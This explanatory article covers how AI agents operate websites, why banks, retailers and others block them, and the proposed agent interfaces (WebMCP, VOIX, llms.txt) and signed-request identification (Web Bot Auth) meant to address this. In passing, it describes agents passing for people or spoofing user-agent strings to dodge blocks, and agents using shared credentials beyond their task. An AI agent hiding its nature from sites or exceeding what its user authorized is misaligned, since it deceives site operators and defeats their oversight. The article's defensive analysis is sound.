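# Dedicated website interfaces for AI agents: effects on scraping, deception and the number of agents

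## How AI agents use websites and why many sites block them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to work towards a goal in several steps, such as reading pages, filling in forms or buying something. Its operator is the company or person that runs it, and its user is the person it acts for. Most agents use websites through the same pages as people. Some sites also have an API, a documented set of requests that lets one program use another's data or functions, but many everyday online tasks have no API that an agent unknown to the site could use.

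Websites are starting to offer agents a dedicated interface, a machine-readable channel that agents are permitted to use. An agent may be able to use it to identify itself, obtain limited permission and sometimes pay. Supporters expect these interfaces to reduce deception and covert scraping, which is automated collection of a site's content that hides where the requests come from or ignores the site's stated rules. Others expect them to make agent activity cheaper and so more common. Both expectations could be right, and both are based on how poorly agents and websites work together now.

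### Returning a jacket on a site built for people

Suppose a user asks an agent to return a jacket that is too small. The agent opens the retailer's site in a browser, signs in as the user, finds the order history, selects the order, looks for the control that starts a return, chooses a reason from a menu, chooses a refund over an exchange, and confirms. A person does this in a couple of minutes without thinking about the separate steps, but the agent has to work out which parts of each page are controls and what each control will do.

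*Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide for web developers by Kulikowski and More, describes three main ways an AI agent can read a page. One is through the page's code, either the HTML or the browser's working model of it (the document object model, or DOM), which records how the elements of a page nest inside one another. If an order contains a jacket and a scarf, each with its own "Return item" button, the nesting shows which button belongs to the jacket.

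An agent can also read the accessibility tree, a summary that the browser derives from the DOM for screen readers and other assistive technology. It leaves out the styling and keeps the role, name and state of each interactive element, such as "button", "Return item" and "enabled". Or the agent can take a screenshot and have a vision model identify the controls by position, size and color. Screenshots are slow and expensive to process, so Kulikowski and More treat them as a backup for pages with a confusing structure.

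Each of these gives the agent incomplete information. Developers often use styling and scripts to make a generic page element look and behave like a button, and the code may not identify it as one. The screenshot shows where the button is, but not what it triggers. Current agents therefore take a list of controls from the DOM and the accessibility tree and check it against the screenshot. Even then, the visual analysis can miss a control that is very small or covered by an invisible overlay, and layout changes between product pages can cause the agent to make mistakes.

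So the agent guesses, clicks, waits for the next page and starts reading again. A wrong guess might begin an exchange instead of a refund. How often this happens depends heavily on the model. Giacomo Zecchini of the consultancy Merj, who began testing browser agents on real sites in November 2025, warns that a scenario that failed in December may pass today, and that a new model may fail somewhere else (Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*). Better models reduce the guesswork, but the retailer still hasn't told the agent which control starts a return, or whether it may use that control.

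### Crawlers, fetchers and agents that act in an account

The jacket agent is one of several kinds of automated visitor, and a dedicated interface would affect each kind differently. A crawler is a program that fetches many pages automatically, for a search index or for AI training. No user is waiting for it, and it rarely signs in to anything. A fetcher opens one or a few pages because somebody has just asked a chatbot a question. OpenAI runs both kinds under separate names. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* explains that OAI-SearchBot crawls for OpenAI's search engine, while ChatGPT-User gets live information to answer a user's query. A third kind of visitor acts inside an account, where it can make changes such as cancelling an order, booking a seat or moving money.

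Cloudflare, which delivers pages and filters traffic for many websites, sorts AI traffic slightly differently, into Search, Training and Agent. The Agent category covers both "chat fetch bots" and agents that operate a browser, because both act in real time for a person (Cloudflare (2026)). This grouping makes sense for a publisher deciding which traffic to allow, but it is too coarse for judging dedicated interfaces, because a fetcher only needs to read pages, while an agent working in a user's account needs authority to act there.

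A "start a return" function that a retailer publishes for agents doesn't help the operator of a training crawler, who wants text in bulk. A price, a license or more effective blocking might change that operator's behavior. A fetcher benefits from a cleaner version of the page that takes less computing to process. The agent returning the jacket benefits most, because it can call a named function instead of guessing how to start the return, provided the site can tell that the user agreed.

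### Robots.txt, CAPTCHAs and bot detection

The oldest tool for managing automated visitors is robots.txt, a public file in which a site's owner names crawlers and asks them to stay away from some or all pages. Amazon used its file this way in 2025 against crawlers and agents from Anthropic, Perplexity and Google, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), and it also added the two OpenAI programs named above. Nothing technical enforces the request, so it works only on operators who choose to honor it.

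It also depends on visitors identifying themselves accurately. Every browser or program identifies itself in each web request with a short text called the user-agent string, which anyone can falsify. A scraper (a program that copies content from pages) can send Chrome's string, so that the rule written for the scraper doesn't apply.

Sites that want to block bots rather than just ask them to stay away use a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out images or ticking a box to confirm that one is human. Bot detection software usually runs behind the test and estimates from indirect signs whether a program is controlling the browser. Typical signs are the request's network address, technical traits of the browser, the speed and order of page requests, and how the cursor moves.

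A customer's agent is a program, so detection software that flags it as one is correct. Like a scraper, it may run in a data center and read pages faster than a person would. The retailer needs to know whose program it is and what the customer allowed it to do, but cursor movements don't show either. If thousands of customers use the same hosted agent, their requests can look like they come from one very active visitor. Cloudflare likewise argues that website operators see the agent but never the person behind it (Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*).

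Sites can also mistake agents for people. An agent that works inside the user's browser, on the user's connection and already signed in, can look very much like the user. This creates an incentive not to disclose that an agent is in use, because agents that identify themselves are the easiest to block.

### The blocks of autumn 2026

These problems became public in September and October 2026, soon after several companies released personal agents for consumers, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Users reported that the agents failed at dozens of tasks on well-known sites. Some companies had decided to block agents from their sites, and they gave quite different reasons.

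Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant from shopping on Amazon.com in September, after asking Meta to remove the site from the assistant. It cited security, privacy and transparency, as Bishop reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). The transparency complaint was that Muse did not identify itself. Amazon made a similar argument in 2025 against the AI company Perplexity, in a dispute that has since gone to court, saying that shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" (Modern Retail). Amazon's security concern may be sincere, but it also has a commercial reason to block agents. EMARKETER interpreted its earlier robots.txt changes as a defense of its advertising revenue, and the company has its own agent, Buy For Me, which buys from other brands' websites.

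The banks' objections to agents are easier to separate from competition for shoppers. On October 13 Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that letting in any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". A spokesperson said the bank refuses third-party agents that try to enter accounts with customers' banking credentials, but supports customer-authorized data sharing through open banking providers (Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). The bank's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, objected in particular to agents that use shared credentials and read the screen to transfer money, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026). An agent with a customer's password can do anything the customer can do on the site, including things its task doesn't require.

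The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks agents that log in as clients for much the same reason. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, called this "not a safe way for our clients to access Schwab". He said that a particular agent might try 30 to 50 times a week, and took this low number to mean that few clients want to hand over their credentials (Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Schwab can only count the attempts it recognizes, so the true number may be higher.

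Schwab does give AI models access another way, through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Schwab controls sign-in there and does not let the model move money. Citigroup and Bank of America have imposed limits similar to JPMorgan's. Robinhood, by contrast, announced in May that customers could connect outside agents that trade without approval of each transaction, so financial firms evidently weigh the risk differently.

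Yelp blocks AI agents because it wants to be paid for access. It accepts non-human traffic only through its paid data licensing program, so an agent trying to join a restaurant's waitlist or get a quote will probably fail unless its operator has a licensing deal (24matins, *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA*, 2026).

Delta is harder to classify. The airline said that it acts against unauthorized automated activity and has no partnership or integration that would let an outside agent search for or book flights, though it is studying the technology. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes a report in The Verge that Delta is preventing agents from booking, but InternetUA notes that the company did not confirm whether it blocks particular tools on purpose. Delta's policy against unauthorized automation is deliberate, but it is unclear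 whether any given booking failed because Delta decided to block that agent.

Walmart appears to have blocked Muse by accident. The retailer is a Muse partner and says it wants to be present where its customers are, including in agents. Yet its site asked Muse to press a button to confirm that the visitor was human, and the agent could fail this check and be ejected. Walmart said it had not designed these checks to stop Muse. 24matins points out that a refusal and a malfunction look the same to the user. Users have also reported that Cars.com and Amtrak stopped working with agents that could previously use them, which could be due to deliberate blocks or malfunctions.

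Some blocks come from default settings that the site's owner may never have considered. Since September 15, 2026, Cloudflare has blocked Training and Agent bots, but not Search bots, by default on pages that display ads, for domains newly joining its service (Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026)). Some users suspected that this change broke Muse. Cloudflare had no specific data to share, and a default for new domains is unlikely to explain trouble at a long-established airline or retailer. Cloudflare has since added controls that let owners set a separate rule for each leading personal agent (Cloudflare).

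Few of these companies reject agents outright. Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, said the retailer will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for, and it is discussing with Meta how Muse should do that (PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026)). Meta is also developing a standard called Poppy with the customer-service company Sierra and others, so that companies can tell when an agent is acting for a customer.

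### How much web traffic is automated

Automated visitors now generate over half of the traffic to the sites that Cloudflare serves, and AI agents' share is growing fastest, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), published on September 30. In June, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, gave a more exact figure of 57.5% for automated traffic. The headline of Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) attributes that share to AI agents, but it covers bots of every kind, including search engine crawlers.

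Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*, the company's public statistics page, defines the measure as the share of HTTP requests for HTML pages. An HTTP request is the message a browser or program sends to ask a site for a file. An agent that opens forty pages to compare jackets therefore counts forty times as much as a person who opens one, so the share doesn't show how many agents or people there are. The share also depends on how Cloudflare, which sells site owners tools for managing bots, sorts bots from humans, and Cloudflare counts a well-disguised agent as human.

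This number could also mislead anyone who uses it to judge dedicated interfaces, because an agent that calls a function through such an interface usually gets back structured data instead of an HTML page. If the jacket agent made two function calls instead of clicking through ten pages, its activity could be left out of the measure entirely, and the automated share might fall even as agents did more.

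### Scraping, deception and volume

Assessing the effect of dedicated interfaces means answering three questions, each of which needs separate evidence. One is whether operators who can get content openly, on stated terms, stop scraping it covertly. The jacket example is little help in answering this, because a company that wants a million product pages for free has no use for a returns function.

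An official interface could also affect deception, which includes both agents that pass for people and pages or tools that mislead agents. It might remove a reason for agents to disguise themselves but still leave them open to being fooled. It could also change the volume of agent activity. Whenever Schwab refuses an agent's login or an agent fails a check at Walmart, the agent can't finish its task. An interface that lets agents finish these tasks makes them more useful, and people may then give them more to do. A retailer could therefore see fewer disguised visits and more automated visits in the same month.

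## Interfaces that list a site's functions for agents

The agent returning the jacket would have to guess much less if the retailer gave it a list of the site's functions and the information each one needs. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, June 2025) argues that websites in general should offer something like this. It calls this an Agentic Web Interface (AWI), meaning an interface designed for agents from the start, instead of for people or programmers. It is a position paper and includes no prototype or measurements of its own.

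### The argument for a separate interface

Lù and colleagues first describe the problems with existing ways for agents to read a web page. A screenshot leaves out whatever the page hides, such as the options in a closed drop-down menu. The DOM contains those options, but also a lot of code that only serves to display the page. The DOM can exceed a million tokens, the short pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and price what a model reads. At $2 per million tokens, an agent that read a page of that size at each of 20 steps would cost about $40 per task. This is close to a worst case, because many agents trim the DOM first.

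APIs avoid both problems but usually cover far fewer actions than the site's pages, so an agent that relies on one often has to go back to clicking. A site's internal API, which its own pages use, is also a security risk because an agent with a powerful enough key could bypass the password prompts and two-factor checks that a person would face.

Lù and colleagues don't expect workarounds in the agents to last. Developers can rewrite a site's code without changing how it looks, or redesign its appearance and keep the code, and either change can break an agent that depended on the old version. They therefore propose six principles for an AWI:

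- Standardized: sites share a defined structure and a common set of actions.
- Human-centric: users keep control, and can pause an agent partway through and change the task.
- Safe: access controls and other guardrails protect users and sites against malicious agents, malicious content and serious mistakes.
- Optimal representations: the agent gets the information it needs for the task and nothing else.
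- Efficient to host: the interface doesn't increase the site's total computing load, even as agent traffic grows.
- Developer-friendly: it fits the site's existing systems, because the site's own developers will have to build and maintain it.

Some of their suggestions are more concrete. A site could make the agent get the user's confirmation before it deletes an account. It could send small versions of the images in a gallery that would otherwise exceed 100 megabytes. It could also limit how many agents use the site at once and queue the rest, so that human visitors never notice the extra load. The queue is most likely to interest site owners, since most of the other benefits go to agents and their users.

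The first principle is probably the hardest to meet. A common set of actions would help agents most, because an agent that could return a jacket at one shop could return one at any other. But competing shops would have to agree on what a return involves and what to call it.

### How WebMCP works

WebMCP is a proposed browser standard that doesn't attempt this agreement. It standardizes how a page lists its functions and leaves each site to decide what they are. Engineers at Google and Microsoft edit the draft specification, the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, which calls the functions "tools". (The W3C, or World Wide Web Consortium, develops standards for the web.)

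A developer adds a function with a few lines of JavaScript, the language of scripts in web pages. Following the pattern that Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, give in Chrome's guide for developers, the retailer could offer the jacket return like this:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: 'start_return',
  description: 'Start a return for one item from a past order.',
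  inputSchema: {
    type: 'object',
    properties: {
      itemId: { type: 'string' },
      reason: { type: 'string', enum: ['too_small', 'too_large', 'damaged'] },
      outcome: { type: 'string', enum: ['refund', 'exchange'] }
    },
    required: ['itemId', 'reason', 'outcome']
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  execute: async (input) => startReturn(input)
});
```

The name and description help the agent's AI model decide when to use the function. The input schema specifies which values the function accepts: an item number, one of three reasons, and either a refund or an exchange. The last line runs `startReturn`, which stands for code that the site's return button already uses. In Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026), the request to begin a public trial, Chrome's engineers hoped that most functions would be thin wrappers like this one, but saw a risk that some sites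 would have to write the same logic twice.

To make the return, the agent opens the order page in the user's browser, where the user is already signed in. It gets the names, descriptions and schemas of the page's registered functions from the browser. The model selects `start_return` and fills in the values, perhaps after calling another function to look up the item number. The browser runs the retailer's code inside the page and passes the result back to the agent, such as a return number and the refund amount. The agent can no longer start an exchange by clicking the wrong button, although the model could still choose the wrong value.

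The annotation in the example marks the action as having real consequences, so that a browser or agent can require the user to confirm it first. Other annotations mark functions that only read data, or flag output that includes text from outsiders, such as product reviews. Annotations are only hints, so the agent or browser decides how to respond to them, and a dishonest site could describe a function falsely.

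WebMCP also has a simpler, declarative option, in which the developer adds a name and a description to an ordinary HTML form instead of writing JavaScript.

Running the function in the user's session avoids a sign-in problem. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group traces the idea to Alex Nahas, an engineer at Amazon, which had set up a large MCP server with thousands of functions in early 2025. MCP relied on a sign-in standard that few of Amazon's internal services supported, but employees' browsers were already signed in to those services. Banks objected to outside agents partly because users had to give them passwords, which WebMCP makes unnecessary. But the agent still works inside a session that has all of the user's powers.

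The browser also has to load a page before an agent can find out whether the site has functions, which Google (2026) lists among WebMCP's limitations. The site still has to serve that page, so WebMCP reduces hosting costs less than Lù and colleagues wanted.

### The Chrome trial and the dispute over standards

In February 2026 Google's *WebMCP is available for early preview* (2026) invited developers to try a prototype. In June Google (2026) opened sign-ups for an origin trial, a time-limited program in which sites can use an experimental browser feature with real visitors. Chromium had approved the trial for Chrome versions 149 to 156 and estimated that WebMCP would ship in version 157. On November 26 Klepper and Beaufort described additions for versions 159 and 160, but still labeled WebMCP an origin trial and warned that it could change. Microsoft ran a parallel trial in its Edge browser,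 and its sign-up page, *WebMCP*, listed an end date of November 17.

By early August, pages in the trial had registered functions through JavaScript about 172 million times, according to a comment by Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer and an editor of the specification, in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026). *Incubation* is the public record of a review by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which examines how proposals would affect the web as a whole. A page registers its functions when it loads, so the number grows with page views even when no agent is present. One large platform could account for much of it. Shopify, for example, has deployed WebMCP to many of its storefronts, with functions for searching the catalog, showing a variant of a product, managing orders and searching the store's policies.

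Farolino contrasted the 172 million with about 20,000 registrations through HTML forms, and took the gap as a sign that developers prefer JavaScript. The minutes of a meeting that week give the HTML figure as a couple of million, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The draft is not on the W3C's standards track. The developers of WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, oppose it, while Mozilla has expressed interest and is discussing changes with Google. The TAG published its thinking so far in late October but had not reached a final verdict.

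The main disagreement is whether agents should get separate functions or developers should improve the HTML that people and agents share. Some TAG members fear that sites would add functions only agents can reach, and that developers would lose a reason to make accessibility improvements that help both screen-reader users and agents. Farolino replied that many tasks, such as adding an overlay in a picture editor, don't fit a form. He also pointed out that Apple's own Siri operates Mac apps through declared functions, even though those apps are already very accessible.

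Idan Levin, whose company nekuda builds WebMCP tools, argued more generally in the same review that HTML rich enough to describe every action, with its inputs, outputs and side effects, would amount to a list of functions anyway. This is a good reply to the claim that better HTML would be enough, but it doesn't address the worry about accessibility, because a shop with a working `start_return` function still has less reason to fix an unlabeled return button.

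### VOIX, server-side MCP and text for agents

WebMCP is one of several alternatives to ordinary web pages that sites can offer agents. They differ most in whether an agent can act through them.

| Interface | What the site provides | Where the agent uses it | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebMCP | Functions with descriptions and input schemas | In a page open in a browser | Read and act |
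| VOIX | Functions and selected information about the page, as HTML elements | In a page open in a browser | Read and act |
| Server-side MCP | Functions that run on the site's server | In any compatible AI application, without a browser | Read and act, as far as the site allows |
| llms.txt | A list of links with short descriptions | In a text file at the site's root | Read only |
| Markdown pages | The text of a page without its layout code | At the page's usual address or a parallel one | Read only |

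*Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) presents VOIX, a research framework from the Technical University of Darmstadt based partly on the principles of Lù and colleagues. VOIX adds two elements to HTML: `<tool>`, which describes a function, and `<context>`, which holds information that the agent needs, such as the current tasks in a to-do list. A browser extension collects both and sends them, with the user's request, to an AI model of the user's choice. The site has no access to the conversation, and the agent receives only the information from the page that the developer put in those elements. The descriptions are part of the page's HTML, which is close to what WebMCP's critics in the TAG want, but JavaScript still carries out each action.

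Server-side MCP doesn't use the page. An AI application connects to the site's server, gets a list of functions and calls them over the network, as with the server that Schwab runs for its clients. Lù and colleagues see two differences between MCP and an AWI. MCP has no built-in record of where the agent is in a task, so an agent that has received a list of white shoes has to request the whole list again to get it sorted by price. MCP also lets each server's developers choose their own names for functions and inputs. A function that fetches a file from the code-hosting site GitHub may need the owner and the repository, while the equivalent for its rival GitLab needs a project number. WebMCP handles the first problem better because the page keeps its state between calls, but it also lets each site's developers choose their own names.

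An llms.txt file and a Markdown page contain only text. *Introducing the Agent Readiness score*, written by Jesus and Morrison for Cloudflare, describes both. The llms.txt format, which dates from September 2024, tells a model what the site is and where to find its important pages. Markdown is a plain way of writing formatted text, and a server can send it in place of HTML when an agent requests it. Cloudflare found that Markdown used up to 80% fewer tokens than HTML. Neither format would help the agent return the jacket, except by giving it the returns policy to read.

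Few sites offered any of this when Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains in 2026, after removing categories such as ad servers. About 3.9% could send Markdown on request. Fewer than 15 sites had either an API catalog or an MCP server card, a file that describes a site's MCP server so that agents can find it. The scan could miss MCP servers without a card, and by default it did not check for llms.txt.

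### Effects on success, time and cost

Evidence that agents do better with functions than with pages predates WebMCP. *Beyond Browsing*, by Song and colleagues, used WebArena, a set of working websites that researchers built for testing agents, to compare agents that browsed, used APIs or could do both. Schultze and colleagues report that the agent that could do both did better than the one that only browsed, and that the result depended strongly on the quality of the APIs.

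Schultze and colleagues tested VOIX at a three-day hackathon, where 16 developers in six teams used it to build six applications. They then timed 11 tasks in three of these applications, from the user's request to the visible change on screen. VOIX finished every task on the first attempt, usually in one to three seconds. Two agents that worked from the ordinary pages took between about 3 and 88 times as long on the tasks they completed. Perplexity's Comet browser took 89 seconds to rotate a triangle, which VOIX did in about one second. The other agent, built with the research framework BrowserGym, took 21 minutes to create a week's training plan, compared with 14 seconds for VOIX. Comet failed one task and BrowserGym failed two.

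These ratios are a poor guide to what a typical site would gain. The three systems used different AI models, and each task has only one recorded time per system. The developers also built the applications around VOIX, so functions for these tasks already existed. Still, a one-step call will generally be faster than a series of screenshots and clicks, regardless of the model.

The teams at the hackathon learned the two HTML elements quickly but had trouble deciding which functions to offer. Schultze and colleagues describe the underlying trade-off. A function that copies a single click is easy to maintain but saves little time, while one that completes a whole task saves a lot of time but doesn't work for users whose goal is slightly different.

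In August 2026, nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026) tested WebMCP itself on a larger scale, giving agents 49 tasks on eight sites, with three attempts at each. Agents using WebMCP succeeded in 97% of attempts, compared with 84% to 94% for agents that used screenshots or page structure. The WebMCP agents were also 3 to 4 times faster, used 4 to 13 times fewer tokens and cost 3 to 11 times less. nekuda has a commercial interest in the result but has published its raw data.

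The gap in success with the best of the other methods is already small, and it may shrink further as models get better at reading pages. The gap in cost should last longer, because an agent that clicks through a site has to read the page again after each step. Both costs are low, though. Several of the WebMCP set-ups had a median cost of about half a cent per task, so an agent that costs 11 times as much still costs only a few cents, far less than the $40 that Lù and colleagues calculated for an untrimmed DOM. The difference matters little to someone returning one jacket, but it adds up for an operator that runs millions of tasks, and lower costs could lead to more use.

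Researchers without a product to sell found a similar pattern for server-side interfaces. The University of Mannheim's *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* compared four ways of using web shops, with GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. One group of agents browsed the HTML pages and another called MCP functions. A third used NLWeb, through which a site answers questions in ordinary language, and a fourth used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the agent searches an index prepared in advance. On search tasks, agents using the three alternatives to browsing had a completion rate about 11 percentage points higher and used 2 to 5 times fewer tokens.

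GPT-5 with RAG performed best overall, completing 79% of its tasks. For finding products, then, much of the benefit seems to come from the agent not having to browse the pages. An index can provide that benefit as well as a list of functions can, but it can't carry out actions such as starting a return.

### Whether agents look for llms.txt

A text file for agents, such as llms.txt, is useful only if agents open it. Cloudflare tested its documentation against that of other large technical sites by giving an agent each site's llms.txt files and asking it detailed questions. With Cloudflare's files, the agent used 31% fewer tokens and reached the correct answer 66% faster than with the average site not refined for agents. But because Cloudflare gave the agent the files, the test doesn't show whether it would have looked for them itself. The other sites also had llms.txt files, so the test suggests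 that short, well-organized files work better than long ones, but it doesn't measure how much better any such file is than none.

The payments company Adyen found that AI bots made 11.6% of more than 10 million requests to its documentation site (Salkever, 2026, *The Web Is Growing a Second Interface*). Most of the generative-AI traffic came from assistants helping developers write code. Adyen added an llms.txt file and Markdown versions of its pages. The bot traffic is good evidence of demand for the documentation, but Salkever does not say how many bots opened the llms.txt file.

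There is more direct evidence about Markdown. In February 2026 Cloudflare tested seven agents, and only three (Claude Code, OpenCode and Cursor) requested it by default. Cloudflare therefore gives every documentation page a second address that always returns Markdown. It also puts a hidden message in each HTML page telling AI agents to stop and fetch the Markdown version instead. Cloudflare would have little need for this message if it expected agents to look for llms.txt or Markdown on their own. Until published server logs show otherwise, it is safer to assume that many agents never open an llms.txt file unless a user, a developer or a link sends them to it.

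### Who is calling, and whether agents have to use the interface

When an agent calls `start_return`, the retailer's code receives an item number, a reason and a choice of refund or exchange. The call doesn't show which company runs the agent, or whether an agent made it at all. Farolino told the TAG that WebMCP has no way to check whether a human is driving the browser. Google designed it mainly for a person at their own computer, but Cloudflare also lets agents call WebMCP functions from browsers that it hosts in the cloud. A server-side MCP server can require the agent to sign in, but it does so through a separate authorization standard, not the list of functions. Llms.txt and Markdown pages are open to anyone who requests them. To identify the operator, a site needs a separate mechanism, such as the signed requests of Web Bot Auth.

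An agent can also ignore the functions and click through the pages. This limits VOIX's privacy protection. An agent that uses VOIX sees only the information that the developer chose to share, but a different agent on the same page can read the entire DOM. Agents will sometimes have a good reason to ignore the functions. A retailer might offer a function for buying a subscription but none for cancelling it, and an agent whose user wants to cancel would have to use the ordinary buttons.

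Publishing functions also does not remove a site's existing blocks. An agent has to load a page before it can find the functions there, so a check like the one that stopped Muse at Walmart can block it first. If the retailer relaxes the check, it lets in other programs too, and some of them may use a catalog search function to scrape more easily. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group warns that agents can call functions at machine speed and that WebMCP defines no standard way to limit how often they do so. A retailer can set its own limits, but it has to distinguish customers' agents from scrapers before it can allow the agents more calls.

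## Signed requests that show which company runs an agent

To allow customers' agents more calls than scrapers, a retailer has to find out whose software is calling. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, lets an operator sign its agent's requests so that a site can check where they came from. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026). On September 1, 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted it as a working draft that could still change.

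The operator has a pair of linked numbers called keys, and it keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software with the private key can compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't use that key to create signatures, and the check fails if somebody has altered the message. The operator therefore doesn't have to agree on a separate password with every site, and a site can check a signature from an operator it has never dealt with.

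### One signed request, step by step

Suppose the company behind the jacket agent uses the domain agent.example and the retailer's site is shop.example. The September draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), covers each step of the exchange.

The company first publishes its public keys in a file at a fixed address, `https://agent.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. When the agent asks for the customer's order page, it adds three headers, which are lines of information sent with a request:

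```http
GET /orders/1234 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1790000000;expires=1790000060;
    keyid="ba3e64...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:dGhpcyBp...:
```

(This example shortens the key's identifier and the signature, and splits one header over several lines.)

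The `Signature-Agent` header gives the location of the keys. `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers: the method (`GET`), the site's domain, the path of the page and the `Signature-Agent` header. It also gives the signature's creation and expiry times, in seconds since the start of 1970, and identifies the key needed to check it. The `Signature` header contains the signature.

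The retailer's server, or a security service in front of it, downloads the keys from agent.example and keeps a copy for later requests. It then uses the matching key to check the signature. Meunier and Major distinguish three results: the signature is verified, the signature is invalid, or the server cannot decide, for example because agent.example is offline. They recommend treating an undecided result as one signal among several, not as a pass or a failure.

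The server has to store each key together with the address that published it. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key at its own address, sign a request with it and name agent.example in the header, and the server would attribute the request to the wrong company.

After a successful check, the retailer applies its own policy to agent.example. It might limit the agent's requests per minute or block it entirely. The signature arrives with the first request, so the retailer can skip the CAPTCHA from the start for an agent it recognizes. This could prevent accidental blocks like the one at Walmart.

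### Expiry and replay

Anyone who copies a signed request, for example at a proxy that forwards it, can send it again. This is called a replay. The signature has to cover the site's domain or the full address of the page, so a copy made at one shop doesn't work at another. But if the signature covers only the domain, an attacker can attach it to any request to the same shop until it expires. The jacket agent also signs the method and path, so a copied signature can only be used to fetch the same order page. The attacker would still need the customer's login to see the order.

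When the agent submits the return, the body of the request may contain the choice between a refund and an exchange. The signature doesn't protect the body unless the agent adds a digest, a short fingerprint of the content, and signs that too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages.

They recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check whether someone has already used a signature (Rijo). The signature on a request that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent sent in August 2025 was valid for an hour, according to headers published by Simon Willison, a software developer.

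That request also included a nonce, a random value that a site can refuse to accept twice. Nonces can stop someone from replaying a request before its signature expires, but the site has to store used nonces and share the list among its servers. The draft doesn't require nonces.

A stolen private key is a bigger problem because the thief can sign new requests. The operator can remove the matching public key from its file, but sites will accept requests signed with the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the file. The example file in the draft lets sites keep a copy for a day.

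### The proposed Signature Agent Card

The headers give the retailer an address, but not the agent's purpose or how many requests to expect. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) of Cloudflare and Amazon propose that operators publish these details in a "Signature Agent Card", a file that software can read. It is an individual proposal and is less advanced than the signing draft.

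A card can include the operator's contact address, the agent's name in robots.txt and the robots.txt rules the agent follows. It can also state how the operator will use the content it collects and how fast the agent will send requests, such as 10 per second on average and 100 at most. Nearly all of these fields are optional, and the format for request rates is unfinished.

One field is set to "fetcher" if a user triggers the requests, or "crawler" if they come from autonomous scanning. Like Cloudflare's Agent category, "fetcher" covers both chatbots that only read pages and agents that act in a customer's account.

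Operators write their own cards, so a site has to decide how much of each card to believe. Comparing the stated request rate with its logs could help the site notice an overactive crawler. But the site has no similar way to check the stated purpose, such as a promise not to train on the site's pages, because the operator uses the text on its own computers.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a private key matching a public key at agent.example signed the listed parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request.

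A scraper's operator can also register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly, so a valid signature isn't evidence of good conduct. If sites block that domain, the operator can start again with another. Meunier and Major accept this, since they designed the protocol for honest operators that want sites to recognize them.

A signature also doesn't show which company owns a domain. The retailer has to know that chatgpt.com belongs to OpenAI and that a similar-looking domain with equally valid signatures does not.

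The connection is less direct when one company's agent uses another company's browser. Amazon's AgentCore Browser, a cloud browser for agents that other companies build, signs requests with a key belonging to Amazon's service, although Amazon plans to add keys for individual customers (Rijo). If a start-up's agent used this browser to return the jacket, the retailer would trace the signature to Amazon. The draft allows the start-up to add a second signature, but the two signatures wouldn't prove that the start-up had authorized the browser to act for it.

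Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a "signed agent" in a way that allows this arrangement. End users generally direct the agent, the browser platform or other infrastructure signs its requests, and the agent complies with Cloudflare's policy. The last condition concerns the agent's conduct, so a signature alone can't satisfy it.

Signed requests also don't identify the user. Meunier and Major advise against giving individual users their own keys, because sites could use the keys to track them. But if all users share the operator's identity, a site that blocks the operator to stop one abusive user also blocks everyone else. In November 2026 Cloudflare offered its customers a partial solution, a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against one user of a shared agent (Rijo).

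The signature also doesn't show that the customer agreed to return the jacket. The customer has to give that permission separately, and many services already use a standard called OAuth for this.

### Which companies sign and check requests

OpenAI signs every request from the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. At launch, this browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, so it could have read the retailer's returns policy but could not have returned the jacket from the customer's account.

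Google signs some requests from Google-Agent, and its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* recommends that sites keep checking network addresses and user-agent strings too. In October 2025, Amazon introduced a preview of signing for AgentCore Browser, which signs each request if the customer turns the option on.

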